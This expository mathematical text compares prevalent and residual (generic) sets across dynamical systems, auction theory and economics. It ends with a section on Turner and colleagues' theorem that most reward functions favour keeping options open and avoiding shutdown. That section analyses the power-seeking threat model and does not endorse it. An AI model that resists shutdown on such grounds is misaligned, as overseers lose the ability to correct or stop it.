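Placing the maps inside a larger vector space does not solve the problem either. We can describe an orientation-preserving map of a circle of circumference 1 by a function F on the whole line with F(x + 1) = F(x) + 1, called a lift. But Lopes and Oliveira point out that the set of lifts is shy among the smooth functions on the line. If φ is a smooth function that does not repeat with period 1, then for any smooth function f, the sum f + cφ is a lift for at most one value of c. Every property of circle maps therefore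 holds only on a shy set.

Constraints cause the same problem in vector spaces. The nonnegative functions in L¹ form a shy set, yet some applications allow only those functions. In economics, for example, a person's endowment of goods can't be negative. Ott and Yorke describe Robert Anderson and William Zame's version of prevalence for such convex sets. It requires the random perturbations to come from arbitrarily small pieces of the set itself.

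For manifolds, Kaloshin follows a proposal that Andrei Kolmogorov made in 1954: to judge whether a phenomenon is exceptional, take a typical family of systems that depends on finitely many parameters, and measure the set of parameters at which the phenomenon occurs. Kaloshin calls a set P of diffeomorphisms strictly n-prevalent if

1. there is an open dense set of n-parameter families in each of which almost every parameter value gives a map in P, and
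2. every diffeomorphism belongs to at least one family in which almost every parameter value gives a map in P.

He then allows countable intersections of such sets. This definition does not require an addition operation on the space. For example, suppose we want to know whether a diffeomorphism of the sphere usually moves the north pole. Given any diffeomorphism f, we can apply f and then a small rotation about a horizontal axis, with one parameter for the direction of the axis and another for the angle. At most one of these small rotations brings the image of the north pole back to the north pole, so almost every map in the family moves the north pole.

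Kaloshin shows that in N-dimensional space, an n-prevalent set with n < N has full Lebesgue measure, whereas a residual set can have measure zero. Ott and Yorke add that every n-prevalent set is also prevalent in the original sense within small regions of the space of maps, in suitable coordinates. Lopes and Oliveira still regard the definition as a hybrid because it uses measure for the parameters within each family but a topological notion, an open dense set, to determine which families count.

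Lopes and Oliveira replace translations with another group of transformations. They work with functions F that have r continuous derivatives and satisfy F(x + 1) = F(x) + 1. The sum of two such functions fails this equation because it rises by 2 when x rises by 1, but the combination (1 − t)F + tG satisfies it for any real number t. For each t ≠ 1 and each G, the map from F to (1 − t)F + tG is therefore an invertible transformation of the space. At t = 2, for example, it reflects every function through G. These transformations and their compositions form the group. A Borel set is shy in the new sense if a single compactly supported measure assigns measure zero to its image under every member of the group. Lopes and Oliveira prove that the resulting prevalent sets are dense and that countable intersections of them are prevalent. They also use the definition to prove a quantitative Kupka–Smale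 theorem on the circle. The method requires a space closed under such combinations. Lopes and Oliveira expect it to extend to tori, but it gives no way to treat a general manifold.

A third approach restores addition by working outside the manifold. In *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth*, Kaloshin and Hunt place the manifold M inside a Euclidean space and extend each diffeomorphism of M to a map of a surrounding region that pulls points strongly towards M. They can then add a small perturbation to the extended map. The perturbed map has an invariant manifold close to M, and its behaviour there corresponds to a new diffeomorphism of M. They stress that there is no unique linear structure, so one must choose one and keep to it throughout. Their results hold for every way of placing M in the Euclidean space.

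### The gap between prevalence and probability

In a finite-dimensional space of functions, if almost every function has a property, then a function drawn at random from any distribution with a density has it with probability one. In infinite dimensions, this fails for every distribution, because each one gives probability one to some shy set.

**Step 1. Every compact set is shy.** Let K be a compact set in an infinite-dimensional space V. Hunt and colleagues look for a probe, in this case a line through the origin whose translates each meet K in at most one point. A direction v fails only if v = α(x − y) for some number α and two different points x and y in K. For each whole number N, the vectors α(x − y) with |α| ≤ N and x and y in K form a compact set. A compact set in an infinite-dimensional space contains no ball. In ℓ², for instance, any ball contains infinitely many points at a fixed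 distance from one another, and a sequence of such points has no convergent subsequence. Each of these compact sets is therefore nowhere dense, so the directions that fail form a meagre set. By Baire's theorem, this set is not all of V, so some line is a probe.

**Step 2. Any probability measure on a complete, separable space is concentrated on a countable union of compact sets.** Let μ be a probability measure on the Borel sets of such a space, and let ε > 0. For each positive whole number k, countably many closed balls of radius 1/k cover the space, so we can choose finitely many whose union has probability at least 1 − ε/2ᵏ. Let K be the intersection of these unions over all k. The complement of K has probability at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. K is closed, and for every k finitely many balls of radius 1/k cover it, so K is compact because the space is complete. Taking ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4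 and so on gives a sequence of compact sets whose union has probability one.

**Step 3.** Each of the compact sets is shy by Step 1, and a countable union of shy sets is shy, so their union is shy. Therefore μ assigns probability one to a shy set and probability zero to its complement, which is prevalent.

In *The gap between probability and prevalence*, Stinchcombe (2001) states the result as follows: for any probability μ on the space, there is a shy set C with μ(C) = 1. He also proves a result he calls loneliness, which concerns an infinite sequence of independent draws from μ and a sequence of distances rₙ that shrinks to zero. For a large class of spaces that includes Banach spaces, the points that lie within rₙ of the nth draw for infinitely many n form a shy set, however slowly rₙ shrinks.

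With probability one, there is a number m such that a Brownian path changes by at most m|x − y|^0.4 between any times x and y. For a fixed m, the continuous functions that satisfy this bound and have |f(0)| ≤ m form a compact set. The union of these sets over m = 1, 2, 3, … is shy and contains every continuous function that satisfies the bound for some m, so almost every continuous function is rougher than a Brownian path.

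If a measure lets us divide the space into countably many pieces of finite measure, then at most countably many disjoint sets can have positive measure. *Examples of non-shy sets* (1994) shows that many groups without a Haar measure contain uncountably many disjoint Borel sets that are not shy. In these groups, no measure of this kind, even an infinite one, has exactly the shy sets as its null sets. Elekes and Nagy give an example with sequences of integers, which works equally well with real numbers. For each set A of positions, take the sequences whose terms are zero or positive at the positions in A and negative everywhere else. Different choices of A give disjoint sets of sequences, and there are uncountably many choices. In a compact set of sequences, the terms at each position are bounded, so we can shift the whole compact set until its terms have the required signs. Any compactly supported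 perturbation therefore has a starting point from which it always lands in the chosen set of sequences, so none of these sets is shy.

The same example also shows that a set can have probability zero under a particular distribution without being shy. If the terms of a sequence are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that they are all positive is zero, but the set of sequences with only positive terms is not shy.

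A prevalence theorem therefore describes what happens when we add a random perturbation, drawn from the same distribution, to each object in the space, so it depends on the space's linear structure. Continuous changes of coordinates with continuous inverses preserve residual sets but may not preserve shy ones. Even on the real line, a continuous, strictly increasing function can map a set of length zero to one of positive length.

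Prevalence also gives little help with claims about more than half of a space. For sets that are neither shy nor prevalent, Hunt and colleagues propose a number between 0 and 1 called relative prevalence. For each compactly supported probability measure μ, they take the infimum and supremum of μ(S + v) over all v. The lower density of S is the best lower bound that any μ provides, and the upper density is the best upper bound. If the two agree, their common value is the relative prevalence of S. Shy sets have relative prevalence 0 and prevalent sets have 1. But the functions in L¹ with a positive integral, which seem to make up half of the space, have no relative prevalence. Adding a large enough positive or negative constant moves all of μ into or out of this set, so its lower density is 0 and its upper density is 1.

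## Where residual and prevalent sets disagree, and how to choose between them

On the real line, a set is prevalent exactly when its complement has length zero. A residual set of length zero is therefore enough to show that the two notions can disagree completely.

### A residual set of length zero

Small open intervals around all the fractions between 0 and 1 form an open dense set, whose total length can be as small as we like. For each whole number k, let G_k be such a set with length below 1/2^k. The intersection G of all these sets is residual. But G lies inside every G_k, so its length is below 1/2^k for every k and must be zero.

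The numbers outside G form a meagre set of full length. The same construction works on the whole line, so the line splits into a meagre set and a null set. If we treated both meagre sets and null sets as negligible, the union of two negligible sets could therefore be the whole line, which isn't negligible.

G is uncountable, so it contains far more than the fractions. The complement of any single point is open and dense, so if we could list the members of G, Baire's theorem would give a member that is not on the list, which is a contradiction.

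Hunt and colleagues give a similar example that we can restate with coin tosses. An endless series of fair tosses gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The chance that tosses n + 1 to 2n are all tails is 1/2ⁿ. The chance that this happens for some n greater than m is at most 1/2^(m+1) + 1/2^(m+2) + … = 1/2^m, so with probability one it happens for only finitely many n. Yet the numbers for which it happens infinitely often form a residual set, because we can follow any finite string of digits with a long enough run of zeros.

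Ott and Yorke apply the same idea to the share of heads in a sequence of coin tosses, written as the binary digits of a number with 1 for heads. If any 100 digits are followed by 9,900 zeros, at most 1 per cent of the digits so far are ones. If 990,000 ones come next, at least 99 per cent are. For a generic number, the share of ones among the first n digits keeps swinging in this way, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. But for a number chosen uniformly at random, the share tends to one half with probability one, by the law of large numbers. Someone who read "generic" as "practically certain" would therefore wrongly expect the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin never to converge.

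### Liouville and Diophantine numbers

Sets like G also occur naturally, in the study of how closely fractions can approximate a number. An irrational number λ is a Liouville number if, for all c > 0 and n > 0, some fraction p/q satisfies

|λ − p/q| < c/qⁿ.

An example is 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and a 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the sixth place gives a fraction with denominator q = 10⁶ and an error of about 10⁻²⁴, or 1/q⁴. Cutting it off after the 24th place gives an error of about 1/q⁵, and the exponent keeps growing as the cutoff moves to later factorials.

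A number μ is Diophantine if fractions approximate it poorly relative to the size of their denominators, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a c > 0 such that |μ − p/q| > c/q^(2+ε) for every fraction p/q. The square root of 2 is Diophantine, since no fraction p/q comes within 1/(3q²) of it.

The Liouville numbers are residual and have measure zero. We can put an interval of radius 1/q³ around each fraction p/q between 0 and 1. There are at most q + 1 such fractions with denominator q, so their intervals have total length at most 2(q + 1)/q³. The sum of these lengths over all q > Q tends to zero as Q grows, so almost every number lies in only finitely many of the intervals. A Liouville number between 0 and 1 lies in infinitely many, so the Liouville numbers have measure zero. They are residual because the intervals with q > Q form an open dense set for every Q, even if we replace the exponent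 3 with any larger integer. The intersection of these countably many open dense sets is residual, and it remains residual after we remove the fractions, which leaves only Liouville numbers. The Diophantine numbers are meagre and have full measure.

The difference matters for maps that resemble rotations. Consider a map of the complex plane of the form

z → e^(2πiα) z + z² f(z),

where f is analytic. Very close to 0, the second term is tiny and the map nearly rotates the plane by a fraction α of a full turn. We can ask whether it is exactly a rotation near 0 after an analytic change of coordinates. Hunt and colleagues cite two classical answers. Siegel proved that it is for almost every α, and specifically whenever α is not a Liouville number. Cremer had already proved that if f is a polynomial other than zero, the answer is no for a residual set of α.

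They also give an example about starting points when the map z → e^z is applied repeatedly. For a residual set of starting points in the complex plane, the orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. But for almost every starting point, the orbit accumulates only on the orbit of 0, which is 0, 1, e, e^e and so on.

### Arnold's circle maps

A milder disagreement appears in a family of circle maps that Vladimir Arnold studied:

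f(x) = x + ω + ε sin x (mod 2π),

with ω between 0 and 2π and ε between 0 and 1. If ε = 0, the map is a rotation and has no attracting periodic orbits. The number ε measures the coupling, which is the strength of the term that disturbs the rotation.

Let S be the set of ω for which the map has a stable periodic orbit. Hunt and colleagues note that S is open and dense whenever 0 < ε < 1. It consists of separate open intervals, one for each rational rotation number (the average fraction of a full turn that the map makes per step). But the total length of these intervals tends to zero as ε tends to zero.

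The widest interval belongs to the fixed points. A fixed point must satisfy ω + ε sin x = 0, up to a multiple of 2π, which is possible only if ω is within ε of 0 on the circle. Inside this range there are two fixed points, and one of them attracts because the slope 1 + ε cos x is below 1 there. The interval therefore has width 2ε. At ε = 0.1 it takes up about 3.2 per cent of the circle, while the interval for period 2, with a width of about ε²/2, takes up 0.08 per cent. Longer periods have even narrower intervals.

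At ε = 0.1, the set S of ω with a stable periodic orbit is open and dense, but a randomly chosen ω has only a few per cent chance of being in it. Neither S nor its complement is null here, so neither outcome is typical in the measure sense. As ε increases from 0, S changes immediately from empty to open and dense, while its length grows gradually from zero.

### Infinitely many attractors

For whole systems, the best-known disagreement concerns the number of attractors. In a one-parameter family of maps of the plane that passes through a Newhouse domain, the parameters at which the map has at least N hyperbolic sinks form an open set for each N, because such sinks survive small changes. In suitable families this set is also dense, because a small change in the parameter can produce a tangency and then a new sink. Infinitely many sinks therefore coexist for a residual set of parameters in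 some interval.

Newhouse and Robinson constructed residual sets of parameters at which infinitely many attractors coexist, and Hunt and colleagues cite later proofs that these sets have measure zero. Infinitely many attractors might also coexist at parameters outside these sets, so the proofs do not establish how likely such coexistence is.

Mathematicians nevertheless hoped that a probabilistic notion of typicality would exclude such systems. Many used a notion based on Kolmogorov's 1954 proposal. As defined in *Complexities of differentiable dynamical systems* (Berger, 2019), a property is Kolmogorov typical for a given number of parameters if there is a residual set of families of maps with that many parameters, and in each of these families the property holds at almost every parameter value. Charles Pugh and Michael Shub conjectured that having finitely many attractors, at least locally,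 is typical in this sense.

*Generic family with robustly infinitely many sinks* (Berger, 2014) disproved the conjecture for maps with a finite number of derivatives. Berger found an open set of families with a residual subset in which every family has infinitely many sinks at every parameter value of size at most 1. The result covers surface maps, which need not be invertible, and diffeomorphisms in three or more dimensions.

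The difficulty is to make each sink persist as the parameter a changes. In an ordinary family, two curves that touch at a = 0 move apart at a steady rate, and a sink that arises from the contact soon disappears. If the distance between the curves instead grows like a³, it is only about 0.000001 at a = 0.01. A very small change to the family can then keep the curves touching for all a between −0.01 and 0.01, and another small change creates a sink for that whole range. Berger calls this kind of contact a paratangency. He constructs an object, the parablender, that forces paratangencies to occur at every parameter value, even after the family changes slightly. He then adds sinks around the points of a fine grid of parameter values, and covers the gaps by repeating the construction with shifted grids. Each stage works for an open dense set of families, so by Baire's theorem a residual set of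 families has infinitely many sinks at every parameter value.

Berger points out that the open set of families might contain only families that cross the space of maps in special directions, and that other families through the same maps might have finitely many sinks at almost every parameter value. Berger, Crovisier and Pujals (2021), in *Germ-typicality of the coexistence of infinitely many sinks*, largely removed this limitation for one-parameter families of locally invertible surface maps. They found open sets of maps such that a generic family within one of these sets has infinitely many sinks for all sufficiently small a. A generic family therefore has infinitely many sinks at an open dense set of parameter values, but that set may not have full measure, as Arnold's circle maps illustrate. Berger and colleagues left open whether having infinitely many sinks is Kolmogorov typical in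 any open set of maps, and whether it is prevalent.

*High order tangencies, paratangencies, and universal dynamics* (Mints and Turaev, 2026) extends part of this picture to diffeomorphisms in dimension two or higher. Under a condition on how strongly the maps contract, any family that enters a Newhouse domain can be approximated arbitrarily closely by families that have infinitely many stable periodic orbits for an open set of parameter values. These approximating families are dense, which is a weaker property than being generic.

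For another kind of complexity, a full-measure result already exists. In *Emergence in dynamical systems*, Berger (2026) asks how many probability distributions we need to describe the long-run behaviour of most orbits to within an error ε. If this number grows faster than any power of 1/ε, the system has high emergence, and in practice nobody can compute its statistics accurately. Berger reports a 2025 theorem, proved with Turaev, that high emergence is Kolmogorov typical in some open sets of smooth symplectic maps (which preserve volume and include many models from mechanics). Adding measure to the definition of "typical" therefore does not always exclude badly behaved systems.

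### The number of periodic points

Periodic points provide a sharper test, because theorems exist for both notions. Kaloshin proved that arbitrarily fast growth in the number of periodic points is topologically generic in a Newhouse domain. However, Artin and Mazur had shown in 1965 that maps whose number of isolated periodic points grows at most exponentially with the period are dense. Kaloshin showed that diffeomorphisms with this property are still dense if all their periodic points must also be hyperbolic.

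Kaloshin's fast growth comes from periodic points where the return map is extremely close to the identity along one direction. A small change can make it exactly the identity on a short stretch, and another can split that stretch into as many hyperbolic points as we like. For example, replace the map x by

x + 10⁻²⁰ sin(10⁶x).

The values change by at most 10⁻²⁰, the first derivative by at most 10⁻¹⁴ and the second by at most 10⁻⁸. Yet the new map has more than 300,000 isolated fixed points per unit of length, all hyperbolic, so they persist under small enough further changes. Repeating the process for longer and longer periods gives the open dense sets to which Baire's theorem is applied.

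But these points are only barely hyperbolic, with slopes that differ from 1 by 10⁻¹⁴. As Kaloshin and Hunt show in *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth*, random perturbations make such small margins unlikely. For a prevalent diffeomorphism with slightly more than one derivative, and for every δ > 0, there is a constant C such that the number of points of period n is at most

exp(Cn^(1+δ)) for every n.

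If C = 1 and δ = 0.1, this allows about 7 × 10⁶⁸ points of period 100, compared with about 3 × 10⁴³ if the exponent were n.

The proof first bounds the margin of hyperbolicity from below. In one dimension, suppose that a map has slope 1 + γ at a fixed point, with γ > 0, and that its second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value. Then no other fixed point lies within 2γ/M of that one, so a lower bound on γ limits how many fixed points can fit in a given interval. Kaloshin and Hunt prove that for a prevalent map the margin at period n is at least exp(−Cn^(1+δ)). They perturb the map by a random power series. Its coefficients of degree k are drawn from a ball of radius r_k, which might be c/k! for a small constant c. They need infinitely many coefficients to control all the periods at once.

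In a Newhouse domain, a generic map has more than exp(n²) points of period n for infinitely many n. A map in the prevalent set has more than exp(n²) such points for only finitely many n, because the bound with δ = 0.5 grows more slowly than exp(n²). The residual set and the prevalent set therefore have no map in common.

Arnold had asked for a proof that growth is at most exponential "with probability one", by which he meant at almost every parameter of a generic family. Kaloshin and Hunt proved a bound slightly weaker than exponential, and they used a different notion of probability one. With Arnold's notion, the claim is false for maps with finitely many derivatives. Berger (2017), in *Generic family displaying robustly a fast growth of the number of periodic points*, found an open set of families in which a generic family has arbitrarily fast growth at every parameter value of size at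 most 1.

In his proof, he first perturbs a family so that every map in it has an invariant circle on which it acts as a rotation by the same Diophantine angle. He then changes this angle to a nearby rational one, which makes every point of the circle periodic, and splits the circle into as many hyperbolic periodic points as he wants.

Kaloshin and Hunt also prove their slow bound for almost every parameter of a "generic" family. This does not contradict Berger's theorem, because they select the families by a measure-theoretic notion, while Arnold's definition uses residual sets. Arnold's definition applies measure only to the parameters within a family, so a topological construction can still produce families in which every member is exceptional in the sense of prevalence.

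Berger left the infinitely differentiable case open but conjectured that fast growth occurs there too. He also cites Masayuki Asaoka, who had already found open sets of area-preserving surface maps, in both the smooth and analytic cases, where fast growth is typical in Arnold's sense.

### Why Kupka–Smale maps are typical in both senses

The Kupka–Smale theorem has a generic version and a prevalent one. Both versions follow if the property consists of countably many conditions, each of which holds on a set that is both open and prevalent. Prevalent sets are dense, so each of these sets is open and dense, and their intersection is residual. The intersection is also prevalent, because countable intersections of prevalent sets are prevalent.

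Transversality conditions usually have this form. Compactness makes them open if we test only finite pieces of the stable and unstable manifolds. Sard's theorem shows that, wherever we start, almost every perturbation in a suitable finite-dimensional family satisfies the condition. In Kaloshin's construction, by contrast, the set of maps with many points of some long period is open and dense, but we reach it only by choosing the perturbation carefully.

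Joly (2008), in *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence*, checked how far this agreement extends for partial differential equations. Smale had generalized Sard's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and obtained a residual set. Joly showed that this set is also prevalent, using a uniform distribution on a finite-dimensional disc as the random perturbation. Many generic results about these equations therefore hold in both senses. For example, in a bounded region with a smooth boundary, the equations of viscous flow have only finitely many steady solutions for almost all forces and boundary conditions. Joly knew of no generic result in the field whose proof he could not adapt, though he did not claim to have covered them all.

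The two notions can also agree about strongly monotone maps. A map on a space of ordered states is strongly monotone if, whenever one state lies below another, the image of the first lies strictly below the image of the second. Wang, Yao and Zhang (2021), in *Prevalent Behavior of Smooth Strongly Monotone Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, proved under mild conditions that almost every starting point of a smooth, strongly monotone map converges to a linearly stable periodic orbit. Other mathematicians had already proved this for generic starting points. But Wang and colleagues also cite an example by Janusz Mierczyński in which a smaller set of convergent starting points is open and dense without being prevalent, so the two notions can disagree even for these maps.

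Residual and prevalent sets can also disagree about continuous curves. Joly cites a theorem that almost every continuous curve in the plane, defined for times from 0 to 1, traces out a set that is the closure of its interior, so the curve fills some area. However, we can approximate any curve by a path of finitely many straight segments, which has area zero, and every curve close enough to this path stays in a thin strip around it. So for each n, the curves that cover an area of less than 1/n form an open dense set, and a generic curve, which lies in all of these sets, covers no area.

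### The case for each notion

One argument for residual sets is that they are useful in existence proofs, such as Banach's for nowhere differentiable functions, because we can choose the perturbations ourselves. Hunt and colleagues accept using them to prove existence and to show that a set is dense. But this doesn't justify reading the result as a claim about likelihood. Prevalent sets are also nonempty and dense, so proving prevalence also proves existence, and it adds information about random perturbations.

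Residual sets also have the advantage that continuous relabellings with continuous inverses preserve them. Joly remarks that it is unclear whether even a smooth relabelling of an infinite-dimensional space preserves prevalence. Berger considers this a substantial problem for dynamics, where maps of a manifold have no natural addition. A defender of prevalence can respond by proving a result for every reasonable choice of addition, as Kaloshin and Hunt partly do. Whether a set is residual also depends on a choice, namely which maps count as close.

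The case for prevalence is that people usually want "almost every" to describe probability. Residual sets match the four properties of null sets that Hunt and colleagues wanted to keep. But Ott and Yorke also require that, in n-dimensional space, the generic sets be exactly those of full Lebesgue measure, which is not true of residual sets. For a parameter such as Arnold's ω, this is a decisive objection to reading "generic" as "likely". If an experimenter draws ω from any distribution with a density, null sets have probability zero, while a residual set may have probability zero or one.

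The argument is weaker in infinite-dimensional spaces because of the gap between prevalence and probability that Stinchcombe described. A prevalence theorem about added noise is relevant to a system subject to random disturbances, but less so if those disturbances differ in form from the perturbation in the proof.

Kolmogorov typicality avoids the need for addition, but Berger notes that some artificial sets are typical for families with d parameters and yet meet every (d + 1)-dimensional surface in the space of maps in a set of measure zero. He therefore suggests requiring a property to be typical for every sufficiently large number of parameters. He also describes a less demanding standard, abundance, which requires a property to hold only on a set of parameters of positive measure in every family from some open set. A property and its negation can both be abundant, much as a stable periodic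 orbit and its absence both have positive probability among Arnold's maps at ε = 0.1.

Genericity matters when one must guard against every small change to a system, and prevalence when one expects only random noise. Suppose a property is generic but its negation is prevalent, as with fast growth in a Newhouse domain. Someone who can choose the perturbation can then always produce the property with an arbitrarily small change, but suitable random noise will almost surely not produce it. Neither notion helps with a property that holds for a substantial share of cases and fails for the rest.

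### A dispute about auctions

Economists have faced the same choice in studying how much a seller can extract from a buyer. The buyer knows how much an object is worth to her and the seller does not, which usually leaves her with some gain from the trade. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) defines full extraction as a menu of contracts that leaves every type of buyer with an expected gain of zero. Under virtual extraction, the seller can make that gain arbitrarily small. To do this, the seller uses a link between what buyers want and what they believe.

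Suppose buyer A values the object at 10 and thinks a rival will bid high with probability 0.8. Buyer B values it at 6 and gives this a probability of 0.4. The seller offers two contracts. The first is a price of 10. The second is a price of 6 plus a bet that pays the buyer 5 if the rival bids low and costs her 7.5 if the rival bids high. B thinks the bet is fair, so she expects to gain nothing from the second contract. A would save 4 on the price but expects to lose 5 on the bet, so she prefers to pay 10, which also leaves her with no gain.

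If A and B had the same beliefs, they would value every bet equally. Any contract acceptable to B would then leave A with a gain of at least 4. Full extraction therefore requires that beliefs determine preferences, meaning that no two types share the same beliefs but value the object differently. The dispute was about whether this condition is typical.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) summarizes the debate over whether models in which beliefs determine preferences are generic. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) showed that they are not generic in a measure-theoretic sense within the universal type space, which contains all possible beliefs about values, about other people's beliefs and so on. Barelli (2009) and Chen and Xiong (2011) replied that the answer depends on the notion of genericity, and that such models are generic in the topological sense. Chen and Xiong (2013)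 then showed that full surplus extraction is also topologically generic. Their proof relies on robustness, meaning that a suitable menu that extracts all but ε of the surplus under one prior (the probability distribution over types) does the same under all priors close enough to it.

Adding a few new buyers to the example shows both effects. Suppose one buyer in a hundred comes from a group who all give the rival's high bid a probability of 0.6, though some of them value the object at 10 and others at 6. Full extraction now fails, and it would fail for any positive share of new buyers, however small. Along this line of mixtures, only the original prior allows full extraction, and a single point has length zero. But approximate extraction is still possible, because a seller who keeps the old contracts leaves at most 6 uncollected from each new buyer, or at most 0.06 per buyer on average.

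So the two sides did not contradict each other, and neither result gives the probability that a real seller could extract the full surplus. Chen and Xiong's robustness result is useful to a seller who would accept a small loss, whichever notion of genericity one prefers.

Measure-like notions sometimes support the positive answer. Ott and Yorke describe a model of financial markets in which each person has an endowment of wealth that varies with time and chance. Araujo and Monteiro proved that the endowments for which an equilibrium exists form a meagre set, so a generic economy has none. Anderson and Zame proved that these endowments are prevalent among the nonnegative ones. An equilibrium exists whenever total wealth stays above some fixed positive level in all circumstances, and adding any positive constant to one person's endowment ensures this. But reducing everyone's wealth almost to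 zero in a very unlikely circumstance can violate this condition while barely changing the endowments in the model's metric.

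## The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open

We can't use volume to determine which option most reward functions favour in the shutdown example, so Turner and colleagues count permutations of rewards instead. Their paper, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021, is the source of the claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open and, for an agent that maximizes its average reward, avoiding shutdown.

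### Options as visit distributions

We can compare an agent's options before choosing any rewards by recording where each policy takes it. A policy's visit distribution is the discounted count of its visits to each state from a given start. A visit t steps ahead counts as γ^t, and if the environment is random, the count is an expected value. At γ = 0.9, an agent that complies has a count of 1 for the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 for "off". An agent that carries on and picks A has counts of 1 for the start, 0.9 for the crossroads and 8.1 for A. The counts for each policy always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

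We get a policy's expected return by multiplying each state's count by that state's reward and adding the results. With the earlier rewards of 1 for off, 1.2 for A and 0 elsewhere, complying returns 9 and going to A returns 9.72.

The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes the agent's options there. The off state has one, since the agent can only stay, and the crossroads has two. Some options can never be uniquely best. For example, if an agent can settle in either of two rooms, walking back and forth between them forever is never strictly better than settling in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and several of their theorems leave dominated options out of the comparison.

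### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose we describe our uncertainty about an agent's reward function by a probability distribution D over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action in a given state is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has at least one optimal policy that takes the action there. If two actions tie, both count as optimal, so their optimality probabilities can add up to more than 1. D can put all its weight on a single reward function, in which case every optimality probability is 0 or 1. A theorem about all distributions therefore covers individual reward functions too.

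The second quantity, POWER, measures how well an agent can do from a state on average, across the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest return the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D, whose rewards must be bounded. We subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the remaining sum into a weighted average of future rewards.

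If D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, off has a POWER of 1/2 and the crossroads has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If the crossroads led to three terminal states instead of two, its POWER would be 3/4. But if D always assigns a reward of 1 to off and 0 to every other state, off has a POWER of 1 and the crossroads has a POWER of 0. We therefore have to choose D before we can rank states or actions by POWER or optimality probability.

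An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. Such an action isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with independent uniform rewards in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a POWER of 2/3. The first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The rankings differ because POWER depends on how much reward the extra options bring, while optimality probability depends only on how often they are best.

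### Orbit majority

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by permuting which state gets which reward. We can also permute a distribution D by applying the same permutation to every reward function drawn from it, and the orbit of D is the set of all distributions that result.

Let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be two quantities that depend on D, such as the optimality probabilities of carrying on and of complying. Turner and colleagues say that f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" distributions if, for every D,

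#{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)},

where # means the number of members. This is orbit majority. It works like a vote in which every member of the orbit supports whichever option it strictly favours, and members for which the two are equal abstain. The first option must win or draw in every orbit.

### Four terminal states

Suppose the crossroads leads to three terminal states, A, B and C, which makes four terminal states including off. Suppose also that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. Then only the state it ends up in matters, so we can ignore the rewards of the start and the crossroads for now.

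Let the four rewards be 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four terminal states. Off gets the reward of 3 in six of these, and then shutdown is best. In the other 18, the reward of 3 goes to A, B or C, and the agent does best by carrying on.

With rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 there are still 24 permutations, but swapping the two 1s or the two 0s changes nothing, so the orbit has only six members. In three of them, off and one other state each get a 1, so complying and carrying on are equally good. In the other three, off gets a 0 and carrying on is strictly better.

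If all four rewards are equal, the orbit has one member, for which everything is optimal. The inequality is then 0 ≥ 0, which holds trivially.

| Rewards | Members of the orbit | Carrying on strictly better | Tie | Shutdown strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| all equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So a statement about "most reward functions" in this sense can include orbits in which no member strictly favours either option, though in this example that happens only if all the rewards are equal. The definition guarantees that carrying on is optimal, perhaps tied with complying, for at least half of every orbit.

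The full theorem permutes rewards among all six states, including the start and the crossroads. If the rewards are all different, there are 720 permutations. Each of the four terminal states has the highest terminal reward in a quarter of them, so the split is 540 to 180, the same ratio as before.

### Why the larger set of options cannot lose

We can show that the members of an orbit that favour shutdown can't be in the majority without listing them all. If off is strictly the best terminal state under a reward function, swapping the rewards of off and A makes A strictly the best, so carrying on is better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit that favours shutdown is paired with its own member that favours carrying on.

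The general proof needs a precise definition of "more options". Let S be the smaller and L the larger of two sets of visit distributions. L contains a copy of S if some permutation φ of the states turns every member of S into a member of L. The permutation may only swap states in pairs or leave them in place, so applying it twice restores the original order.

Suppose a reward function r strictly favours S. Let M be the best return available in S under r, and let m be the best available in L, so M > m. Now permute the rewards by φ.

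1. The copy of S inside L now earns exactly what S earned before. The best return in L is therefore at least M.
2. S now earns exactly what its copy earned before, because φ undoes itself. The copy was part of L, so the best return in S is now at most m.

Since M > m, the permuted reward function strictly favours L. As in the example, φ never sends two reward functions to the same one, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions strictly favour L as strictly favour the alternative. Turner and colleagues use the same argument for distributions over reward functions, both for optimality probability and for POWER. They also show that if L has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then in at least one orbit more favour L than the alternative.

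This result holds at every discount rate, but the copy has to match in timing as well as in number. In the original shutdown example, with two terminal states beyond the crossroads, off is one step from the start, while A and B are two steps away. The visit distribution of complying contains only the start and off, whereas each visit distribution of carrying on contains the start, the crossroads and either A or B. A permutation cannot map two states onto three, so the theorem does not apply.

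In fact, its conclusion can fail there. Suppose the five states have rewards 1, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in some order, and let γ = 0.1. The orbit has 60 members. With so much discounting, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the rewards of off and the crossroads. Off has the higher reward in 27 members, and the crossroads has the higher reward in another 27. In the remaining six, both have reward 1 and the states beyond the crossroads have lower rewards, so the agent does better to comply. Complying is therefore optimal in 33 of the 60 members.

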